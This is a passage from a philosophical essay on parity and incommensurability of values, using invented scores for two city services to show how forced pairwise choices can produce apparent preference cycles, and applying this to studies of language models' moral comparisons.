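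Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, argues that this defence fails because the boundary between "comparable" and "incomparable" may be vague even if Mozart and Michelangelo are not a borderline case of anything. As the sculptors in the series improve, the early ones are definitely worse than Mozart, a few are borderline, and the later ones, including Michelangelo, are definitely incomparable with him. In the same way, a person with a million pounds is definitely rich although "rich" has no exact threshold. The chain depends on what happens at the edge of the region of hard cases, but Jack and Jill disagree about a pair well inside it.

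If that boundary is vague, Chang's principle will seem true even if it is false. No single improvement seems to make a sculptor incomparable with Mozart, just as no single extra pound seems to make someone rich.

A believer in incomparability could instead hold that the boundary between comparability and incomparability is exact, so that one particular small improvement crosses it. The chain would then not be a sorites, but the principle rules out any such boundary. The argument would therefore depend entirely on proving the principle, and the chain would add nothing. Elson concludes that the argument either should be treated as a sorites or rests on a premise its opponents deny. He doesn't claim to have refuted parity, or even to have proved that the argument is a sorites. Proving that would require knowing independently that Mozart and Michelangelo are incomparable.

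### The charge that the principle begs the question

Boot reaches a similar verdict by looking at what changes along the chain. He scores careers on salary and working environment. Career A scores 10 for salary and 5 for environment, and career B scores 5 and 10. Career C scores 1 and 5, so it is worse than B in both respects, and we can tell this without weighing salary against environment.

As C's salary rises, it eventually passes 5. The improved career then has a better salary than B but a worse environment, so comparing them requires a trade-off. Believers in incomparability deny that such a trade-off is possible, and can therefore accept that B is better than C while denying that B is comparable with A. Talentlessi may raise the same problem, since he seems to be worse than Mozart in every respect that matters to creativity.

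Chang could begin the chain with a career that has a slightly better salary than B but a much worse environment. If the extra salary is only a few cents, Boot says, we can ignore it, so we still haven't traded anything off. If it is significant, anyone who calls B better assumes that salary and environment can be balanced, which is the point in dispute.

Even if we grant that B is better than the career at the start of the chain, the steps to A also change what we may rationally choose. We must choose B over the first career, but we may choose either A or B, although they are not equally good. Several philosophers, including Raz, take this as a sign of incomparability. Boot argues that a principle ruling out such a change begs the question against them. He concedes that Chang could make a similar complaint about their position.

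Carlson, who takes no side on whether parity exists, also finds the problem at the first step where a pair that has one of the three familiar relations is followed by a pair that has none of them. A committed defender of the Trichotomy Thesis will reject that step.

These objections show that the chaining argument is not a proof. But anyone who believes in incomparability must still accept that, at some precise or vague point in the series, the composers stop being worse than Mozart and stand in no relation to him at all. Some people will find that harder to believe than a change from "worse" to "on a par". But anyone who already thinks that trade-offs between very different values can fail can explain the change, because the comparison requires such a trade-off only from partway along the series.

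### Whether parity changes how to choose

Boot also argues that parity would make no practical difference. If legal aid and palliative care are on a par, neither is better, so the official may fund either. They are also not equally good, so the choice is not a matter of indifference. Both points hold equally if the two are incomparable in Raz's sense.

Chang has two answers. In *Hard Choices*, she matches each relation with its own response. A rational person chooses the better option, can flip a coin between equally good options, and can only "plump" for one of two incomparable options. Chang regards plumping as a selection that reason does not guide in any way. If the options are on a par, the person can commit to one. The official could put her will behind justice for tenants and so create a new reason to fund legal aid, and she may then have most reason to fund it. She can also rationally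 "drift" into one of the options without committing to it. Chang reserves the word "picking" for equally good options, but plumping and drifting are also picking in the wider sense of selecting an option without judging it better.

Her other answer concerns series of choices. Chang (2005), in *Parity, Interval Value, and Choice*, notes that a person who swaps equally good options always ends up with something as good as she started with. With options on a par, she could move from A+ to B and then from B to A, and end up worse off. So whether it is permissible to choose an option can depend on earlier choices. Boot replies that the same can happen with incomparable options. Chang acknowledges this, but distinguishes a loss that results from rationally justified choices from one that results from choices on which reason gives no guidance.

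That distinction would be hard to observe, because both accounts permit the official to select either service and to remain undecided after a small improvement to one of them. Her record of selections would look the same whether she drifted, plumped or committed herself afresh each time. The same holds for a language model in a forced-choice test, so its selections cannot show whether two options are on a par or incomparable. At most, they could be evidence that the options are incommensurable.

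### Preferences that a reasonable person may have

Rabinowicz explains value relations through the preferences that people ought to have or may have. One option is better than another if everyone ought to prefer it. Two options are equally good if everyone ought to be indifferent between them. He credits Joshua Gert with noticing that the difference between "ought" and "may" leaves room for further relations. Rabinowicz defines two options as on a par if a person may prefer either one to the other.

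Rabinowicz defines incomparability more narrowly than Raz did. For him, two options are incomparable if people ought neither to prefer one of them nor to be indifferent between them. He is unsure whether there are any real cases among options that can both be judged by the value in question. His most promising example is a parent who must choose which of her children to save, where it may be as wrong to prefer one as to be indifferent. Many pairs that Raz would call incomparable are therefore on a par in Rabinowicz's sense. This follows from his definitions, so it doesn't show that Chang was right about what comparability is.

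Preferences in this account are dispositions to choose, and Rabinowicz explains why they can't be judgments that one option is better. An official who knows that legal aid and palliative care are on a par knows that neither is better. If preferring legal aid meant judging it better, she could not reasonably prefer it. But she may be disposed to choose it, and an equally reasonable colleague may be disposed to choose palliative care.

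A permissible ordering is a ranking of all the options that a reasonable person may have. Rabinowicz then defines the relations by looking across all the permissible orderings:

- x is better than y if every permissible ordering ranks x above y.
- x and y are equally good if every permissible ordering ranks them level.
- x and y are on a par if some permissible ordering ranks x above y and another ranks y above x.

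He also allows orderings with gaps, in which a person has no disposition either way. A person can then prefer the first of two options, prefer the second, be indifferent, or have a gap. Any combination of these four attitudes might be permissible as long as at least one is, which makes fifteen possible relations. If all the orderings are complete, two options are incommensurable whenever the permissible orderings disagree about them. Hájek and Rabinowicz (2022) also use a set of permissible orderings to model comparisons of value.

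One of Chang's arguments seems to count against this approach. She holds that if Mozart comes out ahead on one weighting of the aspects of creativity and behind on another, it would be wrong to settle who was more creative by adopting a weighting at random, since there is still a question about which weighting, if any, to adopt. Rabinowicz can agree, because he does not treat a permissible preference as the answer to which option is better. This distinction matters for how researchers word their tests. If they ask what a model would prefer, as Mazeika and colleagues do, a permissible preference is a proper basis for an answer. If they ask which of two acts is morally worse, as Wasson and colleagues do, and the acts are on a par, the true answer is "neither", and a model forced to name one can only choose arbitrarily.

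### The city's choice in numbers

Suppose, with invented figures, that each service has a score for justice and a score for the relief of suffering. Legal aid (A) scores 8 and 2, palliative care (B) scores 2 and 8, and the improved legal-aid service (A+) scores 8.5 and 2. A reasonable person may give justice any weight from 0.4 to 0.6 and relief the rest, so the two weights add up to 1.

If w is the weight on justice, the total for A is 8w + 2(1 − w) = 2 + 6w. The total for B is 8 − 6w, and the total for A+ is 2 + 6.5w. Each value of w produces one complete ordering of the three options.

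| Weight on justice | A | A+ | B | Ordering, best first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 4.40 | 4.60 | 5.60 | B, A+, A |
| 0.49 | 4.94 | 5.19 | 5.06 | A+, B, A |
| 0.50 | 5.00 | 5.25 | 5.00 | A+, then A and B level |
| 0.60 | 5.60 | 5.90 | 4.40 | A+, A, B |

A beats B only if the weight on justice is above 0.5. A+ beats B only if it is above 0.48. Both thresholds lie inside the permitted range, so neither version of legal aid is better than palliative care, and palliative care is not better than either of them. But A+ beats A at every weight, so it is better than A. These are the official's three judgments, and in this model all of them can be true without her being ignorant of anything or "better" being vague.

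The orderings at 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 have the same pattern as an example from Rabinowicz, with Mozart as A, a slightly better Mozart as A+, and Michelangelo as B.

The improvement changes the result for anyone whose weight on justice lies between 0.48 and 0.5, who would now put legal aid first. A beats B on half of the permitted range of weights, and A+ beats B on three-fifths of it. Hájek and Rabinowicz treat commensurability as a matter of degree, so that an option can come closer to being better without being better. The fractions do not predict how often people will choose legal aid, because the model does not assign probabilities to the weights.

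A larger improvement would make legal aid better. If legal aid scores s for justice and still scores 2 for relief, it beats palliative care whenever the weight on justice is above 6/(s + 4). Legal aid wins on every permitted weight if this threshold is below 0.4, which requires s to be above 11. Palliative care wins on every permitted weight if the threshold is above 0.6, which requires s to be below 6. Legal aid starts at 8, so it needs a gain of more than three points, and a gain of half a point leaves the services incommensurable.

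Insensitivity to improvements therefore has limits, which depend on how much reasonable people may disagree. If the permitted weights ran only from 0.45 to 0.55, legal aid would be better if it scored above about 9.3, and palliative care would be better if legal aid scored below about 6.9. With a single permitted weight of 0.5, the services would be equally good when legal aid scored exactly 8, and any improvement would make legal aid better. So anyone who explains a chooser's insensitivity by incommensurability has to say how wide the range of reasonable weights is. If legal aid's score rose to 12 and a language model still divided its selections evenly between the two services, incommensurability would not explain the even split on these figures.

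The exact limits of 6 and 11 result from the exact limits on the weights. It is implausible that a weight of 0.6 is reasonable and a weight of 0.601 is not. Rabinowicz argues that vagueness and incommensurability can coexist. If the set of permissible orderings has vague boundaries, the points at which an improvement becomes large enough are vague too.

### Why the model uses orderings

Gert proposed a simpler model, which gives each option a range of values and counts one option as better than another only if its whole range lies above the other's. On the city's figures, A's total runs from 4.4 to 5.6 and A+'s from 4.6 to 5.9. These ranges overlap, so Gert's model would not count A+ as better than A, even though A+ has the higher total at every weight.

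Chang shows that, under some plausible assumptions, only one rule for comparing ranges allows parity. One option is better than another if neither end of its range is lower and the ranges differ. Options with identical ranges are equally good, and options are on a par when one range lies strictly inside the other. This rule correctly makes A+ better than A. But B's total has the same range as A's, 4.4 to 5.6, so the rule makes A and B equally good and A+ better than B. The ranges don't show that A does well at exactly the weights where B does badly.

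Chang rejects the rule for another reason. Suppose apple, orange and pineapple juice are on a par in taste. A mixture of any two might be better than each of its ingredients without being better than the third juice. Ranges can't represent this, because three options that are on a par under the rule have nested ranges. Anything better than both the option with the widest range and the one with the narrowest must then also be better than the option in between. She concludes that no model based on ranges can accommodate parity.

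A and B are also on a par under a definition that Carlson states using only the relation "better than". He calls one option "almost better" than another if it is not better, but everything better than it is also better than the other option. (He also allows for the mirror image, with "worse" in place of "better".) Two options are on a par if neither is better and some third option is better than one of them and almost better than the other. Legal aid with a justice score of exactly 11 is such a third option. It is better than A but not better than B, because it is level with B when the weight on justice is 0.4. Anything better than it has a higher total at every weight and so is also better than B, which makes it almost better than B. However, Carlson relies on Chang's chaining argument to show that options like A and B are comparable, so his definition gives parity no independent support.

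### Why "better than" never runs in a circle

In Rabinowicz's model, no set of options can form a strict cycle. Suppose x is better than y, and y is better than z. Then every permissible ordering ranks x above y and y above z. Each ordering is transitive, so it also ranks x above z. Therefore x is better than z, and z cannot be better than x. The same reasoning works for a chain of any length and for any range of weights, as long as at least one ordering is permissible.

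This result depends on the requirement that permissible preferences be transitive. Rabinowicz regards that as a possible weakness, because the transitivity of "better than" seems to be part of its meaning, but the model derives it from a requirement on preferences. Philosophers who respond to the small-improvement argument by giving up transitivity will not accept this requirement, and the model provides no new argument for it.

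If the model is right, anyone who judges x better than y, y better than z and z better than x has made at least one mistake, whether or not the options are incommensurable. When a person chooses between A and B, however, the model permits her to use any of the permissible orderings, and it does not guarantee that she will use the same one next time.

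## How forced choices between incommensurable options produce apparent cycles

In the permissible-orderings model, "better than" never forms a cycle, but the choices of someone who judges soundly can, because a forced-choice test makes her pick a winner from every pair. Her record of choices is therefore complete even if her judgments are not. Economists have often defended completeness on the ground that "people, in the end, make choices", a line that *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) quotes. *A Rationalization of the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference* (2019) notes, citing earlier work by Mandler and others, that a consumer with transitive but incomplete preferences may choose in cycles when she has to choose.

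### One pass through three pairs

Suppose a test asks the city official to compare legal aid (A) with palliative care (B), improved legal aid (A+) with B, and A+ with A. She judges A+ better than A and always chooses A+. In the other two pairs she thinks neither service is better, so she tosses a fair coin for each. The four possible results are equally likely.

| Coin toss for A and B | Coin toss for A+ and B | What the record looks like |
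|---|---|---|
| A | A+ | Ranking: A+, A, B |
| B | A+ | Ranking: A+, B, A |
| B | B | Ranking: B, A+, A |
| A | B | Apparent cycle: A over B, B over A+, A+ over A |

On average, one pass in four gives an apparent cycle. The other three look like complete rankings, but they also misrepresent her, because coin flips determined B's place in each of them.

The coins can be biased. If she names A over B with probability p, and A+ over B with probability q, the chance of a cycle is p(1 − q). When p and q are equal, this is at most a quarter, and a strong leaning makes cycles rare. If she picks legal aid nine times out of ten in both pairs, 9 per cent of passes are cyclic.

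The cycle can run in only one direction, because the reverse would require her to choose A over A+. If all three options were incommensurable with one another, she would toss a third coin. Two of the eight possible results would be cycles, which is again one in four, but the two directions would be equally likely. So the direction of the cycles is better evidence of whether she recognised the improvement than their frequency is.

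With more options, picking almost guarantees a cycle. Seven options give 21 pairs and 2,097,152 possible records. Wasson and colleagues calculate that only 5,040 of these records, or 0.24 per cent, are transitive. An official who regarded all seven options as incommensurable and tossed a fair coin for every pair would produce at least one apparent cycle in more than 99 per cent of passes, without misjudging anything. A cycle in a large set of options is therefore weak evidence of error by itself.

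*A Rationalization of the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference* points out that an economist can model cyclic choices with complete but intransitive preferences, or with incomplete preferences under which a person may choose anything that no available option beats. Both models fit the same choices, so deciding between them requires evidence about which choices express a judgment.

### Many passes

When the three questions are repeated many times, the official selects A+ over A with probability 1, A over B with probability 0.5, and A+ over B with probability 0.5. If she thought A and B were equally good, she would still select A over B with probability 0.5, but she would select A+ over B with probability 1.

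Researchers use two conditions to check whether such probabilities fit a ranking. Weak stochastic transitivity requires that if a chooser selects x over y at least half the time, and y over z at least half the time, she selects x over z at least half the time. Strong stochastic transitivity requires that, in the same case, her probability of selecting x over z is at least as high as the larger of the other two probabilities.

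Whether the official meets the weak condition depends on how it treats exact ties. Her choices fit the "weak utility model" as Wasson and colleagues define it, because the complete ranking A+, A, B agrees with at least half of her choices in every pair. But she selects A over B half the time and B over A+ half the time, and she never selects A over A+. Taken literally, the condition therefore fails for A, B and A+ in that order. It holds if at least one of the two starting shares has to be above one half. That reading suits the condition's purpose, which is to detect majorities that run in a circle, because two of her three pairs have no majority.

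Small deviations from 50/50 odds can produce a cycle. Suppose a language model usually chooses A+, a slightly improved version of A, over A. If it chooses A over B with probability 0.51 and A+ over B with probability 0.49, then it favors A over B, B over A+, and A+ over A, which is intransitive. If its leanings in the two comparisons with B are independent and equally likely to go either way, this happens a quarter of the time.

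Asking more questions doesn't remove the problem when a tester counts answers. If a chooser flips a fair coin for each answer and the tester asks about each pair 21 times, so that every pair has a majority, one experiment in four shows a majority cycle. The figure is the same with 2,001 questions per pair, because each option in a pair has exactly a 50 per cent chance of being chosen. If one service were slightly better and the chooser selected it 55 per cent of the time, more questions would make the majority more likely to favour it.

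The strong condition clearly fails. The official selects A+ over A every time and A over B half the time, so the condition requires her to select A+ over B every time, but she does so only half the time. Chawla and colleagues explain that the strong condition holds in any model that gives each option a single score and adds independent random noise drawn from the same distribution. If such a model splits evenly between A and B, their scores are equal, so any other option beats A and B equally often. The model therefore cannot produce insensitivity to sweetening when the chooser reliably recognises the improvement. The cause might still be ignorance, since an adviser who guesses afresh each time which service is better would have the same choice probabilities.

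The measure of violations used by Chawla and colleagues can miss this case. They order the options by their average share of wins, then calculate how far each set of three falls short of the strong condition in that order. With only these three services, A+ wins 75 per cent of its comparisons, B wins 50 per cent and A wins 25 per cent. In the order A+, B, A, the condition requires only that A+ beats A at least as often as A+ beats B and at least as often as B beats A. Both requirements are met, so the shortfall is zero. In a larger set, comparisons with other options might place B above A+ or below A, and the shortfall for the same three services would then be 0.5. A low average shortfall therefore does not rule out insensitivity to small improvements.

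### When the ranking itself varies

In a mixture-of-orderings model, each choice follows a complete and consistent ranking, but not always the same one. *Extended Formulations for Order Polytopes through Network Flows* (Davis-Stober, Doignon and colleagues, 2017) describes a decision maker who is uncertain about her preferences and samples one from a set of permissible states when she has to decide. She therefore gives different answers when interviewed repeatedly.

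Consider three incommensurable services, x, y and z, and three permissible orderings. Each choice follows one of the orderings, with equal chances.

| Ordering, best first | x over y? | y over z? | z over x? |
|---|---|---|---|
| x, y, z | Yes | Yes | No |
| y, z, x | No | Yes | Yes |
| z, x, y | Yes | No | Yes |

Two of the three orderings rank x over y, two rank y over z, and two rank z over x, so the chooser makes each of these choices two-thirds of the time. This majority cycle violates weak stochastic transitivity even though no single ordering contains a cycle. Chawla and colleagues trace the idea to Ramon Llull's thirteenth-century writings on church elections and to Condorcet's voting paradox, in which voters with consistent preferences produce a cyclic majority, as one chooser's orderings do here.

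If she draws a new ordering for every question, a single pass can also be cyclic. The chance is 8/27 for a cycle in this direction and 1/27 for one in the reverse direction, or 1/3 in total.

A mixture of orderings can't explain every pattern of choices. Each ordering can contain at most two of the links x over y, y over z, and z over x, because all three would form a cycle. The sum of the three choice probabilities is the average number of these links per ordering in the mixture, so it can't be more than 2. In the example it is exactly 2. A chooser who selected every link 80 per cent of the time would have a sum of 2.4, which no mixture of orderings could explain. Wasson and colleagues use an equivalent inequality, with the last link written in reverse.

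The official's fair coin flips also reach the limit without exceeding it. She chooses A over B with probability 0.5, B over A+ with probability 0.5, and A+ over A with probability 1. She would produce the same probabilities if she ranked the options A+, A, B half the time and B, A+, A the other half. So with these three options, we can't tell from the choice probabilities whether she flips a coin or follows varying rankings.

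Biased picks can push the sum above this limit. Suppose the official picks A over B 60 per cent of the time, but A+ over B only 50 per cent of the time, perhaps because the longer description of A+ puts her off. The sum is then 2.1. A mixture of orderings cannot produce this, because every ordering that ranks A+ above A and A above B also ranks A+ above B. If every ordering in the mixture ranks A+ above A, improving legal aid can't make it less likely to be chosen over B. This need not hold when the official is merely picking, because her selections aren't judgments about how good the services are.

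The weak condition and the limit on mixtures are separate tests. Wasson and colleagues give an example in which a chooser selects x over y and y over z every time, but splits evenly between x and z. She satisfies the weak condition, but her links sum to 2.5, which is above the limit. If her unanimous selections express judgments, they imply that x is better than z, so she should always select x over z, and incommensurability cannot explain the even split. In their opposite example, she selects x over y and y over z 60 per cent of the time, but x over z only 40 per cent of the time. This violates the weak condition, but the links sum to only 1.8, so a mixture of orderings can explain it.

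### Six services that no mixture can reproduce

With up to five options, a set of choice probabilities fits some mixture of orderings if every set of three options respects the limit of 2. With six or more, further conditions must also hold. In *Primary Facets of Order Polytopes*, Doignon and Rexhep (2015) collect the number of inequalities in the shortest complete list: 40 for five options, 910 for six, 87,472 for seven, and at least 488,602,996 for eight. Wasson and colleagues, who use seven options, avoid the list by having a computer search for a mixture of the 5,040 possible orderings that matches a model's probabilities.

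These further conditions matter because someone with a sound partial ranking can violate them. Suppose the city considers three broad programmes, each weak on one value, and three specialist services, each strong on one value. The scores are invented.

| Service | Justice | Relief of suffering | Education |
|---|---|---|---|
| b1 | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| b2 | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| b3 | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| a1 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
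| a2 | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| a3 | 1 | 1 | 8 |

The specialist services a1, a2 and a3 are partners of the broad programmes b1, b2 and b3 respectively. Each broad programme is better than the two specialist services that aren't its partner, because it scores higher than both on all three values. The specialist service a1 is six points ahead of its partner b1 on justice and nine points behind on each of the other two values, so it is better overall only if justice has a weight above 0.6. If a reasonable person may give any one value a weight of up to 0.7, with the weights adding up to 1, then a1 and b1 are incommensurable, and so are the other two pairs of partners.

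Two values can't both have a weight above 0.6, so no weighting puts more than one specialist service above its partner. The same holds for any complete ordering that respects the clear comparisons, even one not based on weights. If an ordering ranked a1 above b1 and a2 above b2, the clear comparisons would also require it to rank b1 above a2 and b2 above a1. These rankings form a cycle, with a1 above b1, b1 above a2, a2 above b2 and b2 above a1, which no ordering can contain.

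Suppose the official always selects the better service when one is better, and otherwise tosses a fair coin. She selects each specialist service over its partner half the time, so these three probabilities sum to 1.5. In a mixture of orderings they can't sum to more than 1, because each ordering ranks at most one specialist service above its partner. So no mixture can reproduce her choices, even though every set of three options stays within the limit of 2. Two pairs would not be enough to show this, because their probabilities would sum to exactly 1.

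Under the permissible-orderings model, the official may toss a fair coin between a1 and b1 even though most reasonable weightings favour b1. How often she picks each option doesn't have to match the share of weightings that favour it. She selects the better option in all six pairs that have one, and the other nine pairs have no better option.

The example counts against an inference by Wasson and colleagues, who hold that nobody is warranted in attributing moral weighing to a model if no process that ranks moral values could have generated its choices. The official weighs the values and follows them where they settle the matter. If her choices fail a mixture-of-orderings test, they don't come from complete rankings, but they could still come from a partial ranking combined with picks.

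Davis-Stober and colleagues, like Doignon and Rexhep, also study mixtures of incomplete rankings. In those models, the probability of preferring x to y and the probability of preferring y to x can sum to less than 1, because the chooser sometimes prefers neither. A forced-choice test makes the two choice shares sum to 1 for every pair, so it allows only complete rankings. To use the models with incomplete rankings, a researcher has to let the chooser decline to rank a pair.

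### Habits that make a cycle stable

So far the official has picked by chance, so her cycles appear in some passes and not in others. Suppose instead that whenever neither service is better, she habitually names the one with the shorter description. "Legal aid" (A) is shorter than "a palliative-care team" (B), which is shorter than "legal aid with a few more hours of help each week" (A+). She then selects A over B and B over A+ because their descriptions are shorter, and A+ over A because it is better. This habit makes her repeat the cycle in every pass, whichever service the question lists first.

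All three links now have a probability of 1, so they sum to 3, the maximum. Her record looks the same as if she judged each option better than the next, but only one of the three choices reflects a judgment. If she followed her habit in every pair, she would also choose A over A+, and her choices would form a consistent ranking by length instead of a cycle.

The way researchers sample a language model's answers can also produce a stable cycle. Suppose the model gives A a probability of 0.51 against B, and B a probability of 0.51 against A+. At a temperature of 1, it picks each option about half the time. At a temperature of 0, it almost always picks the likelier answer, so it chooses A over B and B over A+. If it also chooses A+ over A, its choices form a cycle that repeats in nearly every trial. That stability comes from the temperature setting and is weak evidence of how strongly the model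 favours A over B or B over A+.

Habits tied to position behave differently, because their effect depends on the order of the options. A model that always picks the first service in a hard pair will produce a cycle if the questions list A before B and B before A+. If both questions reverse the order, the same habit gives the ranking A+, B, A. A cycle that appears in only one order is therefore more likely to come from picking or position bias than from a settled moral judgment. Averaging over the two orders would hide the habit.

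Researchers can't treat all such effects as random noise. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) argues that preferences also change systematically with how the options are presented. It is replying to the suggestion that people's preferences are close enough to complete, with occasional random fluctuations in what they express. A picking habit would produce such systematic changes, but people who do rank the options might also be influenced by the wording. Varying the length of the descriptions, or other morally irrelevant details, would show whether a stable cycle depends on them.

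### Asking all the pairs in one conversation

Most tests of language models put each pair in a separate prompt that doesn't include the model's earlier answers, so the model can't use them to keep its picks consistent. If it follows one of several orderings, it may use a different one in each prompt. Coin tosses and varying orderings can then give the same choice probabilities for the three services, as the official's case showed.

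Asking about all three pairs in one conversation can distinguish an official who tosses a fair coin for each comparison with B from a chooser who picks one ordering at random and keeps to it. Suppose both always select A+, a slightly improved version of A, over A itself, and the chooser is equally likely to pick the ordering A+, A, B or B, A+, A. Over many conversations, both select A over B half the time and A+ over B half the time. But the chooser never produces a cycle within a conversation, because whenever she selects A over B, she also selects A+ over B. The official selects A+ over B in only half of the conversations where she selects A over B, so a quarter of her conversations are cyclic. The chance that she would produce no cycle in twenty conversations is about 0.3 per cent.

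A lack of cycles doesn't prove that the chooser held an ordering from the start. She might pick freely from the first hard pair and then make her later answers fit. Someone who commits herself to one of two options on a par, as Chang describes, could do this, and so could a language model that generates answers consistent with the earlier ones in its context.

Varying the order of the questions can reveal whether a chooser's earlier answers constrain her later ones. Suppose she tosses a fair coin unless her earlier answers, together with the fact that A+ is better than A, settle the choice. If she compares A with B first, she selects A in half of the conversations and must then select A+ over B. In the other half she tosses a coin between A+ and B, so she selects A+ over B three-quarters of the time overall. If she compares A+ with B first, she selects A+ in half of the conversations and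 then tosses a coin between A and B. In the other half, selecting B over A+ commits her to selecting B over A, so she selects A over B only a quarter of the time overall.

| How the chooser answers | Conversations with a cycle | A+ over B, after choosing A over B | Do the rates depend on which pair comes first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new coin toss for each hard pair | 1 in 4 | Half the time | No |
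| One ordering, drawn at the start and held | None | Always | No |
| A free first pick, with later answers made to fit | None | Always | Yes |

A language model may also change its answers during a conversation for other reasons, such as a tendency to repeat the last label it gave. Testers would therefore need to vary the labels and the positions of the services as well as the order of the questions. Even then, the comparison shows only how the selections depend on one another. Testers could not use it to tell a model that follows a permissible ordering from one that consistently but wrongly ranks legal aid as better, because neither would produce cycles.

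### Selections that picking does not explain

Every permissible ordering ranks A+ above A, so the incommensurability of legal aid and palliative care is no reason to select A over A+. A chooser who selects A has overlooked the improvement, misread the question, let the labels or positions influence her, or mistaken the extra hours for a drawback. If a model selects A over A+ in 10 per cent of trials, its answers in the hard pairs probably contain errors too, and a tester should allow for them before attributing any cycle to picking.

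Incommensurability also doesn't explain a cycle in which the chooser claims, for every pair, that the option she chose is better. She isn't picking arbitrarily in any of the pairs, and in the permissible-orderings model at least one of her claims is false.

Some theories allow preferences to be both incomplete and cyclic. *Social Choice Under Incomplete, Cyclic Preferences* starts with a person who judges options by several criteria and prefers one option to another only if all the criteria agree, so the person's preferences are incomplete wherever the criteria conflict. It also finds no obstacle to allowing cyclic preferences in collective choice, at least under rules that rely only on counting.

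Human data contain signs of both departures. *Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses a 2014 experiment in which 154 people each made 50 investment choices. In each round, participants divided a budget among three assets at new prices. Each asset paid out in one of three possible states, only one of which had a known probability.

Dembo and colleagues looked for two kinds of inconsistency. In a pairwise reversal, someone chooses one portfolio when they could afford a second, and elsewhere chooses the second when they could afford the first. In at least one of these choices, the rejected portfolio would have left them money to spare. The researchers take this as a sign of incompleteness, because a person who always chose the best affordable portfolio according to a complete preference would never do it. They take a longer cycle that contains no such reversal as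 a sign of intransitivity. Twenty people showed neither pattern. The other 134 all made at least one pairwise reversal, and 25 of them also had longer cycles that contained no reversal.

These are weaker signs than the labels suggest, since a person with complete preferences might also reverse a choice through carelessness or a change of mind. The inconsistencies were also mostly small. For the median participant, shrinking every budget by 3.6 per cent would have removed them all. The choices concerned money, so they are at best indirect evidence about moral comparisons.

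Dembo and colleagues say that preferences can be coherent in principle even if they are incomplete and their strict part may cycle, but add that nobody has yet tested such a model against data. Coherent here means that the mathematics contains no contradiction. An economist could use the theory to describe a chooser who prefers A to B, B to A+, and A+ to A, but the theory gives no reason to believe that each of these services is morally better than the next.

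## Preference cycles measured in language models

A chooser who picks between incommensurable options can produce apparent cycles without misjudging anything. The measured frequency of such cycles in language models depends a good deal on how researchers count them. In 2025, Mazeika and colleagues drew sets of three from a list of 500 outcomes and estimated how likely each model's choices were to form a cycle. The rate fell as models became more capable, and was below 1 per cent for the largest. In 2026, Wasson and colleagues found cycles in two-fifths of the sets of moral comparisons they tested.

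### Few cyclic triads, many sets with a cycle

Wasson and colleagues used one-sentence descriptions of wrongdoing that psychologists had written for research on Moral Foundations Theory, which holds that people's moral judgments rest on a few distinct concerns. Each described act violates one of seven principles: authority, emotional care, physical care, fairness, liberty, loyalty or sanctity. About thirty people had rated how wrong each act was on a five-point scale, and the researchers sorted the descriptions by these ratings into six blocks, from most to least severe. Each block has one description per principle, which gives 21 pairs per block. In the fourth block, for example, a woman swerves her car to run over a squirrel (physical care), and a coach's wife sponsors a bake sale for her husband's rival team (loyalty).

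Five models judged every pair in both orders: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek V3.2 and xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast. Each choice set contains one model's 21 choice probabilities for one block in one order, and there were 60 sets in total. The majority choices formed at least one cycle in 24 of them.

Each set contains 35 triads (groups of three descriptions), and one cyclic triad is enough to put a set among the 24. Wasson and colleagues list 39 cyclic triads in total out of 2,100, or just under 2 per cent. If chance had decided every majority, about a quarter of the triads would have been cyclic, and fewer than one set in 400 would have been free of cycles. All five models' choices were therefore far more orderly than random choices would have been.

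A rate of 2 per cent is much closer to the earlier finding, but the two rates are not strictly comparable. Mazeika and colleagues calculated the chance of a cycle from the choice probabilities, whereas Wasson and colleagues looked only at which option had the majority. The options also differed, and the 500 outcomes include receiving a kayak, a 10 per cent fall in global poverty and a devastating asteroid impact. Many sets of three contain options so far apart in value that even a careless chooser would rank them consistently. Few of the outcomes are moral choices, and the 23 models all date from 2024 or earlier.

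Mazeika and colleagues also found that larger models chose more confidently, and more consistently across variations of the same comparison. They took this as a sign that larger models have more complete preferences, but acknowledged that it does not show whether the choices are coherent. A model with a firm habit for picking between options would also choose confidently and consistently.

### How firmly the models followed a ranking

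Wasson and colleagues put each choice set through three tests. The first checks whether a single ranking agrees with at least half of the model's choices in every pair, the second raises that threshold to 90 per cent, and the third checks whether any mixture of orderings fits the choices.

| Model | One ranking, at least 50% in every pair (of 12 sets) | One ranking, at least 90% in every pair (of 12 sets) | Some mixture of orderings (of 12 sets) | Same result in both presentation orders (of 6 blocks) |
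|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| All models | 36 of 60 | 8 of 60 | 13 of 60 | 4 of 30 |

The 90 per cent column is a poor measure of disorder. An official who ranked 20 pairs firmly and tossed a coin for the 21st would fail, even if the options in that pair really were incommensurable. DeepSeek's majorities usually formed a ranking, but every set had at least one pair in which it did not follow the ranking firmly. The pass counts do not show whether it has one ranking and applies it unreliably, or ranks some pairs and picks arbitrarily in others.

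All 13 sets that fit a mixture of orderings are among the 36 that fit a single ranking at the weaker level. A mixture can produce a majority cycle, as in Condorcet's paradox, but none of the 24 sets with such a cycle in this experiment fit a mixture.

### Reversing the order of the descriptions

Listing two acts in the opposite order should not change which one a model judges worse. Wasson and colleagues compared the two orders for each model and block, and in 26 of 30 cases the orders gave different rankings or different cyclic triads.

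That count treats small and large changes alike. GPT-5.2's two rankings for the most severe block differ only in that authority and sanctity swap fifth and sixth place. We would expect adjacent acts to swap if they were about equally wrong, or if they were incommensurable and the model had to pick.

In Grok's results for the fourth block, physical care ranked first and loyalty last in the original order, but loyalty ranked third and physical care sixth in the reversed order. Grok's answers in the reversed order therefore leaned towards ranking sponsoring a rival team's bake sale as morally worse than deliberately running over a squirrel. This is an error, because the two acts are not plausibly incommensurable.

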